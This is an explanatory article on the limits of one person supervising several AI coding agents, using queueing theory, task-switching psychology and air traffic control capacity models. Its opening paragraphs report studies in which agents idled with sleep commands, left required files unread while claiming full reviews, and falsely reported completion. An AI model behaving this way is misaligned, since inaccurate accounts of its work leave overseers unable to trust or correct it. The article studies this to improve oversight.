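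An agent can also be running without doing any work. In another part of the study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work for a set period. Of the 158 Astra runs whose records they could classify, 14 included a command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. A timer that counted activity would have recorded those runs as productive. This may be rare in ordinary use, since people don't usually tell an agent to keep going for an hour.

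The more serious problem is that an agent may report success when the work is wrong or incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks with a set of files they had to read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Runs with such false claims were also more likely to miss planted defects. These were test scenarios, so the rates may not match everyday work.

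Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done, in a test where agents had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This small sample suggests that a supervisor can mostly trust an agent's report that it couldn't finish, but still has to check claims of completion.

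An agent might misunderstand its task in the first minute, work for another 39 and report success. By the original definition, its neglect time is one minute, because its performance is no longer acceptable after that. A supervisor who only times how long the agent runs would put it at 40. With 5 minutes of interaction, that supervisor would calculate a fan-out of nine, when the true figure is 1.2. The supervisor can only discover the difference by checking the result.

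Interaction time therefore has to include the time spent checking the agent's work. If those 5 minutes cover only giving instructions and glancing at the agent's summary, and a proper check takes 15 more, the fan-out for a 40-minute task is three instead of nine. Two people who are equally quick and have equally good agents may run different numbers of them because they disagree about how much checking the work needs.

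The limit can be even lower for a supervisor who wants to read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, several times faster than anyone can read them. Even at the slower rate, an agent writes 2,800 lines in 20 minutes. Someone who reads 40 lines a minute needs 70 minutes to read them, which gives a fan-out of about 1.3. Agents also spend time running tests and looking through files, so the real fan-out should be higher. But a developer who keeps five agents busy writing code all day almost certainly leaves most of it unread.

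## What happens when several agents need the same person at the same time?

The fan-out formula gives the number of agents one supervisor can handle if they need attention one at a time. Real agents stop at irregular moments. Two may ask a question in the same minute, and then nothing needs attention for half an hour. We can calculate the delay this causes with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The supervisor is like the only clerk in a post office, and the agents' questions and finished results are the customers.

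### Why waits lengthen before the supervisor runs out of time

For someone who only reviews finished work, utilisation is the share of the time they are busy. It equals the arrival rate (the number of results that come in each hour) divided by the service rate (the number they could review in an hour without a break). If a review takes 10 minutes on average, the service rate is six an hour, so three arrivals an hour keep the reviewer busy half the time.

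In the simplest model, results arrive at random moments and review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is then:

time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

When three requests arrive an hour, the average request takes 20 minutes. When 5.4 arrive an hour, it takes 100 minutes, so 80% more work makes the average request take five times as long.

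| Results arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Average time until review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4.2 | 70% | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes | 100 minutes |

A reviewer can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, so a backlog has to be cleared in the spare time that follows it. At 50% utilisation, an hour's worth of backlog takes about two hours to clear. At 90%, the reviewer has only six spare minutes in each hour, so the same backlog takes about ten hours.

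Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the waits before review in the table would halve. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how AI can lengthen waits by making task times more uneven. In their example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, but 15% of the drafts contain errors that the check misses, and each of these later needs more than two hours of repair. The average task takes 51 minutes of human time instead of 60. Yet if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait by their formula is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens waits only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the time it saves then matters more than the unevenness.

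Little's law relates these waits to the size of the pile. In a stable system, the average number of items present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays. At 5.4 arrivals an hour and 100 minutes each, an average of nine results are waiting or under review, compared with one at three arrivals an hour. John Little published a proof in 1961, as he recalls in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, any number of reviewers and any order of review, as Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains. If a team has 12 open pull requests on average and closes four a day, each stays open for about three days on average. If the pile grows every week, the system isn't stable and the calculation doesn't apply.

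### A fixed number of agents

In the model so far, results keep arriving however long the queue is. But an agent that has stopped to ask a question can't ask another until someone answers. O'Reilly's *12.6 Finite Population Model (M / M / 1 with Finite Source)*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a factory with five machines that sometimes need repair. The more machines are waiting for repair, the fewer are still running and could break down. Engineers call this the machine repair problem.

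The agents in the fan-out example work for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention. If both times vary randomly around those averages, you can calculate the average waits by adding one agent at a time. An agent can't queue behind itself, so when it stops, the average number of agents ahead of it is the same as the average number waiting or being helped in a team with one fewer agent.

1. A single agent never waits. It spends 5 minutes of every 25 with the supervisor, or 0.2 of its time.
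2. With two agents, each finds an average of 0.2 agents ahead of it. Each of those takes another 5 minutes on average, even if the supervisor has already started on it, because of the way times vary in this model. Waiting and attention together take 5 × 1.2 = 6 minutes, and a full round takes 26. On average, 2 × 6 / 26 = 0.46 agents are with the supervisor or in the queue.
3. With three agents, waiting and attention take 5 × 1.46 = 7.3 minutes, so the wait alone is 2.3. A full round takes 27.3 minutes, and 3 × 20 / 27.3 = 2.2 agents are working at any moment.

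Repeating the step gives the figures for larger teams:

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Agents working | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 16 minutes |

The supervisor can handle 12 interactions an hour, and each one gives an agent enough work for 20 minutes. That makes 240 minutes of agent work per hour, so the average number of agents working can't exceed four, however many there are. Going from five agents to eight raises that average by only 0.7. With 20 agents, each would wait about 75 minutes for 5 minutes of the supervisor's attention.

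According to the fan-out formula, one supervisor can handle five of these agents, with four working while the supervisor deals with the fifth. If the agents need help at random times, only 3.2 are working on average. The supervisor is also idle a fifth of the time, even though the average agent waits 6 minutes, because the idle moments and the queues come at different times.

Finished work follows this pattern only if each agent waits for its result to be checked before it gets another task. Many supervisors start a new session as soon as one finishes and put off checking the result. The number of questions waiting for an answer still can't exceed the number of agents, but unchecked results can then accumulate without limit.

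### Which agent to answer first

Suppose three agents are waiting. The first to stop needs a 20-minute review, the next a 5-minute answer and the last a 2-minute answer. If the supervisor handles them in order of arrival, they get back to work after 20, 25 and 27 minutes, which adds up to 72 minutes of idle agent time. If the supervisor takes the shortest job first, they get back to work after 2, 7 and 27 minutes, which cuts the idle time to 36 minutes for the same 27 minutes of the supervisor's work.

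Serving the shortest job first can leave a long review waiting all day while short questions keep arriving, even if the review matters most. Smith's rule, a standard result in scheduling, deals with this by dividing the harm from each minute's delay by the time the job will take, and serving the highest ratio first. The 20-minute review should therefore go ahead of the 2-minute answer only if delaying it does more than ten times as much harm per minute.

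A supervisor should answer the riskiest request first when the agent behind it is still running, or when the supervisor is likely to be tired or rushed by the end of the queue. An agent that has stopped before making a dangerous change does no harm while it waits, so risk alone doesn't justify answering it first. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the wait with the time in which someone can still undo an action. If the wait is longer, asking a person is "structurally too slow", and reordering the queue helps only if it brings that case forward. A stricter rule about when agents must ask also lengthens the wait for every request, because it produces more of them.

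The best order can also depend on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives an example with agents that can search old records for an answer while they wait. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably fail. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task, C, is also waiting and only the person can resolve it, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A fixed priority score for each task therefore can't always give the best order. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another came within 0.07% of the optimum on average. The method used estimates of how likely each search was to succeed, which a supervisor rarely has.

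Even a good order may not help if people have trouble following it. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of presenting robots' requests for help. Some operators saw all the requests and chose among them, some received them in order of arrival, and some received the shortest first. Shortest first matched the best result on every measure except the number of missed victims, where order of arrival did better. In other experiments, a selection strategy that should have been better brought no improvement. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had suspected that operators did worse because they could no longer choose when to switch.

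### When more work arrives than one person can check

If eight results arrive every hour and the reviewer can check six, the backlog grows by two an hour, or 16 over an eight-hour day. The reviewer can stop it growing by spending less than seven and a half minutes on each result. To get back to a 20-minute turnaround, the reviewer would have to cut each review to about five and a half minutes, roughly half the original 10 minutes.

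Reviewing faster can cause results to come back for another review. Suppose a quarter of reviews lead to corrections by the agent that need another full review. With three new results an hour, the reviewer then has to do four reviews an hour, and the total time each result spends waiting or under review doubles from 20 minutes to 40. With 5.4 new results an hour, the reviewer would have to do 7.2 reviews an hour and could no longer keep up.

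Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how a sensible reviewer would respond to congestion. The reviewer estimates the chance that a draft contains an error and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of the reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Time spent on one draft delays every other draft in the queue. The busier the queue, the more delay each check causes, and the higher the chance of error must be before a draft is worth checking. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky drafts became more common while the arrival rate stayed the same, and this threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer now let through a draft with a one-in-four chance of error, which they would have checked before. The numbers are invented, but a reviewer can start letting riskier drafts through without laziness or misplaced trust, simply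 by trying to keep the queue moving.

A review queue can also slow down even as people check less of the work. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% at a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Substantive reviews, those with written comments, still never regained their earlier speed.

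### How much time to leave free

Experiments with human operators support stopping well short of full utilisation, though their results differ on whether performance drops sharply past a particular point. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis cite a 1978 study of air traffic control in which delays rose rapidly once controllers were busy 65% to 75% of the time, and a 2007 study in which people redirecting missiles did markedly worse above 70%. In their own experiment, 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. The chance of an error rose in roughly a straight line, from about 28% when the students had been busy a third of the time to about 36% at 90%. So 70% looks more like a useful rule of thumb than a point where performance suddenly worsens. In the machine repair example, a 70% limit would mean four agents, one fewer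 than the fan-out formula allows.

Busy people also take longer to notice when something needs their attention, which the simple queue leaves out. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) tested 74 people and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. Adding this effect to a queueing simulation made its predictions more accurate. A model with a fixed service rate will therefore tend to overestimate how well one person can supervise a large team of agents.

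An operator's spare time may be useful even when no agent is waiting. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people direct simulated bomb-disposal robots, alone or in pairs. In the harder version, each person in a pair kept over a third fewer robots busy than someone working alone, and answered 42% more questions on a side task that measured spare attention. The pairs had little use for that attention, because extra robots hardly sped up the search of five buildings and the remaining mines became harder to find. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a robot's performance rose while the operator attended to it and fell when the operator neglected it. The simulated team did best when the operator was free half the time, with about five robots instead of the maximum of ten.

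Whetten and colleagues say the 50% figure depends on their assumptions, including that extra attention always improves a robot's work until the robot is performing at its best. With coding agents, a supervisor who has a free half hour might use it to catch an agent's wrong assumption early, or might interrupt an agent that was doing fine.

### Where agents differ from machines waiting for repair

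An agent waiting for an answer can often work on another part of its task, unlike a broken machine waiting for a mechanic. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. Letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves may also help. In one worked case, this option led the agent to ask at once instead of searching first, which raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. The total cost still fell slightly because the task finished sooner. An agent that asks few questions therefore does not necessarily make better use of its supervisor's time.

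Agents are also less independent than the model requires. If a shared test suite breaks, all eight may stop within a minute, and waits would then be much longer than the averages in the table. Starting five similar tasks together may cause the same kind of rush, which the supervisor can ease by staggering them.

The repair model also assumes that the mechanic knows at once when a machine has stopped. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, drones spent far longer waiting for operators to notice them than waiting in the queue. If a developer misses an agent's question in a hidden window, noticing it could take longer than the 6-minute average wait for five agents.

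Finally, the calculations assume that the supervisor moves between agents instantly. *An M/M/m/n Queue for the Shortest Distance Priority Machine Interference Problem* models a mechanic walking between machines, and finds that going to the nearest one keeps the most machines running. For a supervisor, the nearest agent is probably one on the same project as the last, because there is less to remember before answering it. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, include this kind of delay by measuring how long operators take between finishing with one vehicle and starting on another. If moving between agents adds 2 minutes to each 5-minute interaction, the supervisor can manage fewer than nine interactions an hour instead of 12, and the ceiling drops from four working agents to 2.9.

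## What does it cost to switch between agent sessions?

The 2 minutes in that last example combine two effects that psychologists study separately. Switch cost is the slowdown and extra errors when a person changes from one simple task to another, and it lasts a fraction of a second. Resumption cost is the time a person spends, and the errors they make, in working out where they left off in a task. This can take minutes with complex work, so it accounts for nearly all the time a supervisor loses by moving between agents.

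### Switching between simple tasks

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people a letter and a digit together, such as "A7", in one of four squares on a screen. People judged whether the digit was odd or even when the pair was in either of the top two squares, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when it was in either of the bottom two. The pair moved clockwise from square to square, so people did each task twice in a row and knew which was next. They were still slower and less accurate on the first item after each change. Having up to 0.6 seconds to prepare reduced the delay, but much of it remained even with 1.2 seconds.

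Monsell (2003), in *Task switching*, attributes the cost partly to the old task staying active in the mind for a while and partly to the time it takes to set up the new one. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, report that the cost appears even when people choose when to switch. They also describe a further cost, in which people respond more slowly in a series that mixes two tasks than in a series with only one, even on items where the task hasn't just changed.

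A supervisor can ignore these delays as lost time. Fifty switches at a full second each would take less than a minute a day.

### Picking up a task after leaving it

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that goals are ordinary memories and fade like any others. Older theories of problem solving treated them like a stack of papers, where a person deals with the newest goal on top and then finds the previous one underneath, unchanged. In the paper's model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal usually directs what the person does.

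Switching to a new goal takes a little time because that goal has to become more active in memory than the remains of all the old ones. Once the person turns to something else, the goal's activation falls. *Interrupting Problem Solving* describes this decline as a power function of the time since the person last thought of the goal, so it is steep at first and then slows. Meanwhile, newer goals have become more active, so the person can recover the old one only with a cue they associate with it. The cue has to be present both when they leave the task, to form the association, and when they return.

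Altmann and Trafton tested the model against the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you often have to put one goal aside to achieve another. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people in the middle of a similar puzzle. People took longer to retrieve their goal when it had been suspended for longer or when the interruption was more complex. A move in a puzzle is far simpler than a code review, so these experiments are more useful for identifying what makes it harder to return to a task than for estimating how long returning takes.

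They do suggest a drawback to agents that can work alone for a long time. A longer neglect time raises fan-out, but the supervisor also comes back to each agent after a longer absence, probably spent dealing with several others.

### Where the figure of 23 minutes comes from

The informatics researcher Gloria Mark's studies of office workers did not measure how long people take to recover their concentration after an interruption, though the popular claim that it takes 23 minutes goes back to her.

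For *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an observer followed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company, timing everything they did to the second. The formal observations lasted about three days per person and totaled more than 700 hours. The researchers grouped phone calls, emails and documents that served one purpose into a "working sphere", roughly a project. On average, people spent 11 minutes in a sphere before they switched or something interrupted them. They returned to 77% of their interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. In between, they worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres.

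With data on 36 people, the average became 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Mark gave this figure in an interview with Gallup and in her slides for a 2008 talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking*. Both times, it was the average delay before people resumed interrupted work on the same day, and they did about two other pieces of work in between. Someone who left a report to take a 10-minute call, spent 13 minutes on email and then resumed the report without trouble would count as taking 23 minutes.

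Early coverage stayed fairly close to this finding. A press account quoted by Poynter (2005), a journalism institute, gave 25 minutes as the time "to return to that task". In UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article, the finding had become that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". If that were true, twenty returns to an agent would take up nearly a whole working day. Mark's figure is closer to how long a session might wait before its supervisor returns, which delays the agent but doesn't take up the supervisor's time.

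The time people took to return also varied widely. In the study of 24 people, the standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences must have pulled the average up, and most returns probably came much sooner. People resumed 90% of this work without visible prompting, after an average of 21 minutes. They resumed the rest only when prompted by a phone call or a colleague, after an average of more than an hour. They had also spent less time on those tasks before the interruption, about 9 minutes compared with 13. That fits the idea that people need time to commit a goal to memory. A developer who starts a session with one quick sentence between two other jobs may be especially likely to forget it.

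People in Mark and colleagues' study described having difficulty finding their place when they returned to a task. Some worked on something else until they remembered what they had been doing. One said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing." The study didn't time how long people took to find their place.

A later experiment, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), came closer to measuring the lost time. In it, 48 people, mostly German students, answered batches of 12 emails as a personnel manager. In some batches, a "supervisor" interrupted them by phone or instant message about every two minutes. Surprisingly, people finished interrupted batches faster, in about 20.5 minutes compared with 22.8 minutes for uninterrupted ones, not counting the interruptions themselves. They made no more errors, but they wrote shorter emails and reported more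 stress, frustration and time pressure.

The researchers concluded that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. Their faster work may have hidden a delay after each interruption. So a supervisor who switches all day may finish no later but feel more strain. The students were answering simple questions from a fact sheet, which leaves much less room for hurried mistakes than reviewing an agent's code does.

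### When the work goes on without the supervisor

An agent session, unlike a half-written document, usually changes while its supervisor is away. The supervisor has to remember what they wanted from the agent, find out what it has done since, and decide whether the original concern still matters. Even a perfect memory of the session can mislead them, because the problem they remember may be gone. A developer may come back determined to stop an agent from changing a database, when the agent has already found a way to leave the database alone and has made a different questionable choice elsewhere.

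The agent's progress can also remove the cues that would help the developer resume. Mark and colleagues gave the example of a blinking cursor after the last typed word, which shows a writer where to carry on, and noted that such cues get lost when people open other windows. In an agent session, the line the developer was looking at may have scrolled out of sight under pages of new output. By Altmann and Trafton's account, the new output can't replace that line as a cue because it wasn't there when the developer left.

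Reading everything the agent has written would take too long. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single user task, and an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the output from one task takes over 13 minutes. Someone who spends 2 minutes on it can read about 15% of the words and has to rely on a summary for the rest or leave it unchecked.

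Giving every task to one agent in one long session shifts the switching from the supervisor to the agent, and agents are bad at it too. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on two versions of 200 tasks. In one version, the agent received the requests for a single task in order. In the other, the same requests were mixed with requests for four other unfinished tasks on the same project. Each task had its own copy of the files, so any confusion came from the conversation and not from clashing edits. On average, the agents' success rate was 11.5 percentage points lower when they had to switch. They mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of their progress. Separate sessions spare the agents this switching, but the supervisor then has to do it.

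### What developers notice

Records of developers at work show a change in context switching that many developers don't report. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed activity in code editors made by JetBrains from October 2022 to October 2024. The study compared 400 people who used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 with 400 who never used it. It measured context switching by counting how often each person returned to the editor from another window, such as a browser.

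The monthly count of returns rose by an average of 6.4 each month among the AI users and fell by 7.6 among the others. By the end of the two years, that adds up to about 150 more returns a month than at the start for an AI user, or roughly seven more per working day, and about 180 fewer for a non-user.

The researchers also asked 62 developers who had used AI for coding how it had affected their context switching. Of these, 53% had noticed no change, 26% thought they switched more, and 21% thought they switched less. One of them, a system architect, said that AI saved the few seconds it used to take to search the web. Sergeyuk and colleagues see a gap between what people do and what they notice, and attribute it to the limits of judging one's own behaviour in hindsight.

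That may be right, but the comparison is loose. The survey and the logs covered different groups of people and measured different things. The survey defined context switching as moving between tasks or thought processes, but a developer who copies an answer from a chatbot into the editor changes windows without changing tasks. The AI users were also more active in the editor overall, so AI may not have caused the difference. The logs count switches but don't show how much time anyone lost.

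In the laboratory, people can tell that switching tasks slows them down. In *Introspection Is Not Always Blind to the Costs of Multitasking*, Bratzke and Bryce asked people to estimate their response time after every trial, and the estimates were longer when the task had just changed. People may still have little idea of how much time they lose to switching over months. A supervisor would do better to time how long it takes to resume each session over a day than to trust a general impression.

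The logs end before running several agents at once became common. They record people moving between an editor and an assistant, usually while working on one thing, so they don't measure how much people switch when supervising several agents.

### A day with eight sessions

Suppose a developer has 8 sessions, returns to each one 6 times a day, and needs 2 minutes each time to get back into it:

8 × 6 × 2 = 96 minutes

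Reorientation alone takes a fifth of an eight-hour day. If each of the 48 visits also includes 5 minutes of useful work, supervision takes 4 hours without reorientation and 5 hours 36 minutes with it. This raises the developer's utilisation from 50% to 70%, the level at which operators in some of the earlier studies began to struggle.

The 2 minutes is an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. At 30 seconds per switch, reorienting takes 24 minutes a day. At 5 minutes, it takes 4 hours, leaving the developer no time for anything except the agents. The true figure must vary a lot within a day, since approving a harmless command requires hardly any context, while judging a redesign may require all of it.

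Returning to each session less often saves time, but each return may take longer because there is more to catch up on. If the developer returns to each session 3 times instead of 6, and each return still takes 2 minutes, the total falls to 48 minutes. If each return takes 3 minutes, the total is 72 minutes, and the developer saves only half as much time. The agents may also have waited longer for answers or gone further in the wrong direction.

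### What makes it easier to return

It helps to stop at a natural breakpoint, such as the end of a review. Office workers studied by Mark and colleagues found interruptions more harmful in the middle of a task. People who sat beside their teammates had more of their stretches of work interrupted than people who sat apart (63% compared with 49%), but they worked longer before switching (about 12 minutes compared with 10). The researchers suggest that neighbours waited to interrupt until they heard a phone call end. A coding agent's question arrives whenever the agent happens to stop, but the supervisor can usually finish the current review before answering, which leaves the agent idle for a while.

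Ignoring alerts would solve only part of the problem, because 52% of the interruptions in that study were people interrupting themselves. For a supervisor, this would include checking on an agent that hasn't sent an alert.

The evidence on whether related tasks are easier to switch between is mixed. The office workers said that interruptions about their current project were often useful, while those about other projects were disruptive. In the email experiment, people took the same time whether the questions concerned personnel matters or the number of hot dogs for a company party. Similar tasks can also be easier to confuse. Rogers and Monsell found that switching slowed people more when the screen included a character that belonged to the other task, and the agents that Chang and colleagues tested mixed up requirements from the same project. Running two sessions on one project probably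 saves the supervisor from having to recall how the project works, but makes it easier to send one agent an answer meant for the other.

Notes can help with both parts of returning, but the supervisor and the agent need to write different ones. The agent can summarize what has changed for the supervisor. Chang and colleagues found that short summaries of each task and selected relevant history also helped agents recover from switching, raising the share of tasks they solved by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points. But the agent's summary can't include what the supervisor was thinking when they left. If Altmann and Trafton are right, the best cue for that is one the supervisor creates before leaving and sees again on returning, such as a note at the top of the session to "check what happens when the list is empty".

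## How do air traffic control and driverless vehicle fleets limit one person's load?

Air traffic control organisations estimate in advance how much traffic each controller position can take, and other staff help to hold traffic back when a forecast exceeds that number. Controllers don't choose how many aircraft to handle, whereas a developer usually decides alone how many agent sessions to open.

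Aviation authorities divide airspace into sectors, each with a controller or small team responsible for the flights inside it. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) defines a sector's capacity as the number of flights its controllers can handle in a given time without endangering safety or becoming overloaded.

Controllers' attention limits the number of aircraft in a sector long before space does. Welch, Andrews and colleagues calculated in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* (2007) that the minimum distances between aircraft would allow about one aircraft per 30 cubic nautical miles. They estimated that a team can handle at most 16 aircraft in a typical sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, or one per 625.

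### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

In 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a simple formula for its Monitor Alert Parameter, the number of aircraft in a sector that triggers an alert. The formula assumes that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time. An FAA expert traced this figure to observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches, in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a set of answers from a workshop held by the UN's aviation agency. The limit is the average time an aircraft spends in the sector divided by 36 seconds, or five thirds of that time in minutes. If aircraft take 9 minutes to cross:

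limit = 9 × 60 / 36 = 15 aircraft

The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) lists aircraft limits by crossing time, from 5 aircraft for a 3-minute crossing to 18 for a crossing of 11 minutes or more. Local staff could raise or lower a limit by three, or by more if traffic managers and controllers' representatives agreed.

This is close to the fan-out calculation, with an aircraft's time in the sector in place of an agent's activity time. It also leaves no slack, because 15 aircraft needing 36 seconds each take up all 9 minutes. Controllers can handle this many aircraft partly because peaks are short. Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, checked the sectors around New York on one day in July 2007 and found that few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than 2 minutes.

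The cap of 18 compensates for the formula not counting the extra attention an aircraft needs when it stays in a sector longer. Without the cap, a sector that takes 24 minutes to cross would have a limit of 40.

FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) announced that a workload model would replace the table from February 2019. The table used flight time alone, so it didn't account for how complex the traffic was or how that complexity changed over time. It also covered only single sectors, although controllers often run two or more as one. Under the current order, FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the limits come from the workload model, and local staff can still adjust them.

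### Adding up the work

The FAA's 2025 slide deck *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* explains the newer method. Analysts estimate how long controllers spend on each task, such as accepting an aircraft from a neighbouring sector, changing its altitude, scanning the screen or keeping two aircraft apart. They add up these times for each 15-minute period and set the threshold at 90% of that period, or 810 of 900 seconds.

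They then sort the periods by type of traffic, because a controller can handle more aircraft in some conditions than in others. In the FAA's example, the sector's limit is 22 aircraft when they are cruising and easy to keep apart. It drops to 17 when controllers have to delay aircraft and work hard to separate them. Weighting each limit by how often that type of traffic occurs gives an overall limit of 20.

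Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes how EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, simulates controllers' work. As each simulated flight crosses a sector, it generates tasks that each take a fixed time, such as answering the pilot's first call, looking for conflicts and clearing a descent. Working controllers from the centre being simulated help set the tasks and check the simulation.

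The sector is full when these tasks take 42 minutes of an hour, or 70%. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work that the simulation can't time, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Flynn and colleagues explain that analysts find the sector's capacity by simulating a day's traffic several times with random changes to when flights arrive. If the busiest hour produces less than 42 minutes of work, they add flights until it reaches 42. The number of flights entering the sector in that hour is its capacity.

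The American 90% and European 70% thresholds differ partly because they count different work. The FAA's model includes scanning among the tasks it times, while the European one leaves general watching to the remaining 30%. Automation may also account for some of the difference. In the ICAO answers, the FAA's expert said that the US can use a high threshold because its systems relieve controllers of other duties.

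Brazil's method makes only 40% to 60% of a controller's time available. The FAA's slides give an example in which aircraft take 12 minutes to cross a sector and each needs six radio exchanges of 9 seconds. With 60% of the time available, one controller can handle eight aircraft:

0.6 × 720 / (6 × 9) = 8

The old American table allowed 18 aircraft for the same crossing time. A percentage limit for someone supervising AI agents would be just as ambiguous unless it was clear whether reading, remembering and thinking counted as work.

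### Why the same count can mean different amounts of work

Controllers' managers didn't always trust the old formula. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, compared the formula's results with the limits in use at the Miami control centre in 2015. The formula gave 18 aircraft for one sector where the centre had set the limit at 10, and about 11 for another where the centre had set it at 15.

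The first sector had a confusing mix of flights, with crossing times ranging from 3 to 27 minutes even after leaving out the shortest and longest 15%. With the same exclusions, times in the second sector ranged only from 4 to 9 minutes. Hanson and colleagues suspected that uniform traffic was easier to handle and that the centre had learned this from experience, though they had no record of the centre's reasons. The formula's results also depended on which week of data was used. Switching to another week from the same autumn changed a sector's result by 1.9 aircraft on average and by 4.6 at most.

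Averages can also understate the work in the hardest hours, because the same number of flights could produce very different amounts of work in the European simulations. For one sector of the Maastricht control centre, the average relationship between flights and work gave an estimated capacity of 49 flights an hour, compared with an official figure of 33. Flynn and colleagues argued that people responsible for safety should be pessimistic. When they left out the easier-than-average situations, their estimate fell to 43.

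Welch and colleagues tried to explain such differences by dividing a controller's work into four kinds. Background work, such as setting up displays, doesn't depend on the traffic. Transition work comes with each aircraft that enters and leaves. Recurring work, such as monitoring, continues for as long as an aircraft is in the sector. Conflict work arises when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. With *N* aircraft, the share of the controller's time that is taken up is:

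workload = background + *aN* / crossing time + *bN* + *cN*² / sector volume

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for how much work each kind of task involves. The last term contains *N*² because every additional aircraft could conflict with all the others. Here are the results for a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross, using the paper's task times:

| Kind of work | Share of time with 8 aircraft | Share of time with 16 aircraft |
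|---|---|---|
| Background | 10% | 10% |
| Transition | 10% | 20% |
| Recurring | 5% | 11% |
| Conflict | 10% | 38% |
| Total | 35% | 79% |

Doubling the number of aircraft therefore more than doubles the work. Welch and colleagues set the limit at 80%, the point at which controllers in an earlier simulation reported that their sector was full.

The researchers checked the model against the busiest five minutes in each of 455 sectors over three days of clear weather. Only ten sectors had more aircraft than the model allowed. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the researchers had adjusted some task times to fit observed traffic, and many sectors never had enough aircraft to test their limit.

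In Welch's later model, fitted to almost 9,000 daily peaks from across the US, conflicts took the most time only in very small sectors. Elsewhere, recurring work such as monitoring took the most, and it rose by 44% if every aircraft was climbing or descending. The new model's errors were only about 15% smaller than those of the flight-time formula at its best. But the old formula counted all the work as handing aircraft from one sector to the next, so anyone using it to decide what to automate would have chosen the wrong task.

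Agents on separate projects resemble aircraft in a very large sector, while agents changing the same program are more like aircraft in a small one. A developer can't use the aviation figures to estimate how many minutes either kind of work will take.

### What happens when a sector is about to fill up

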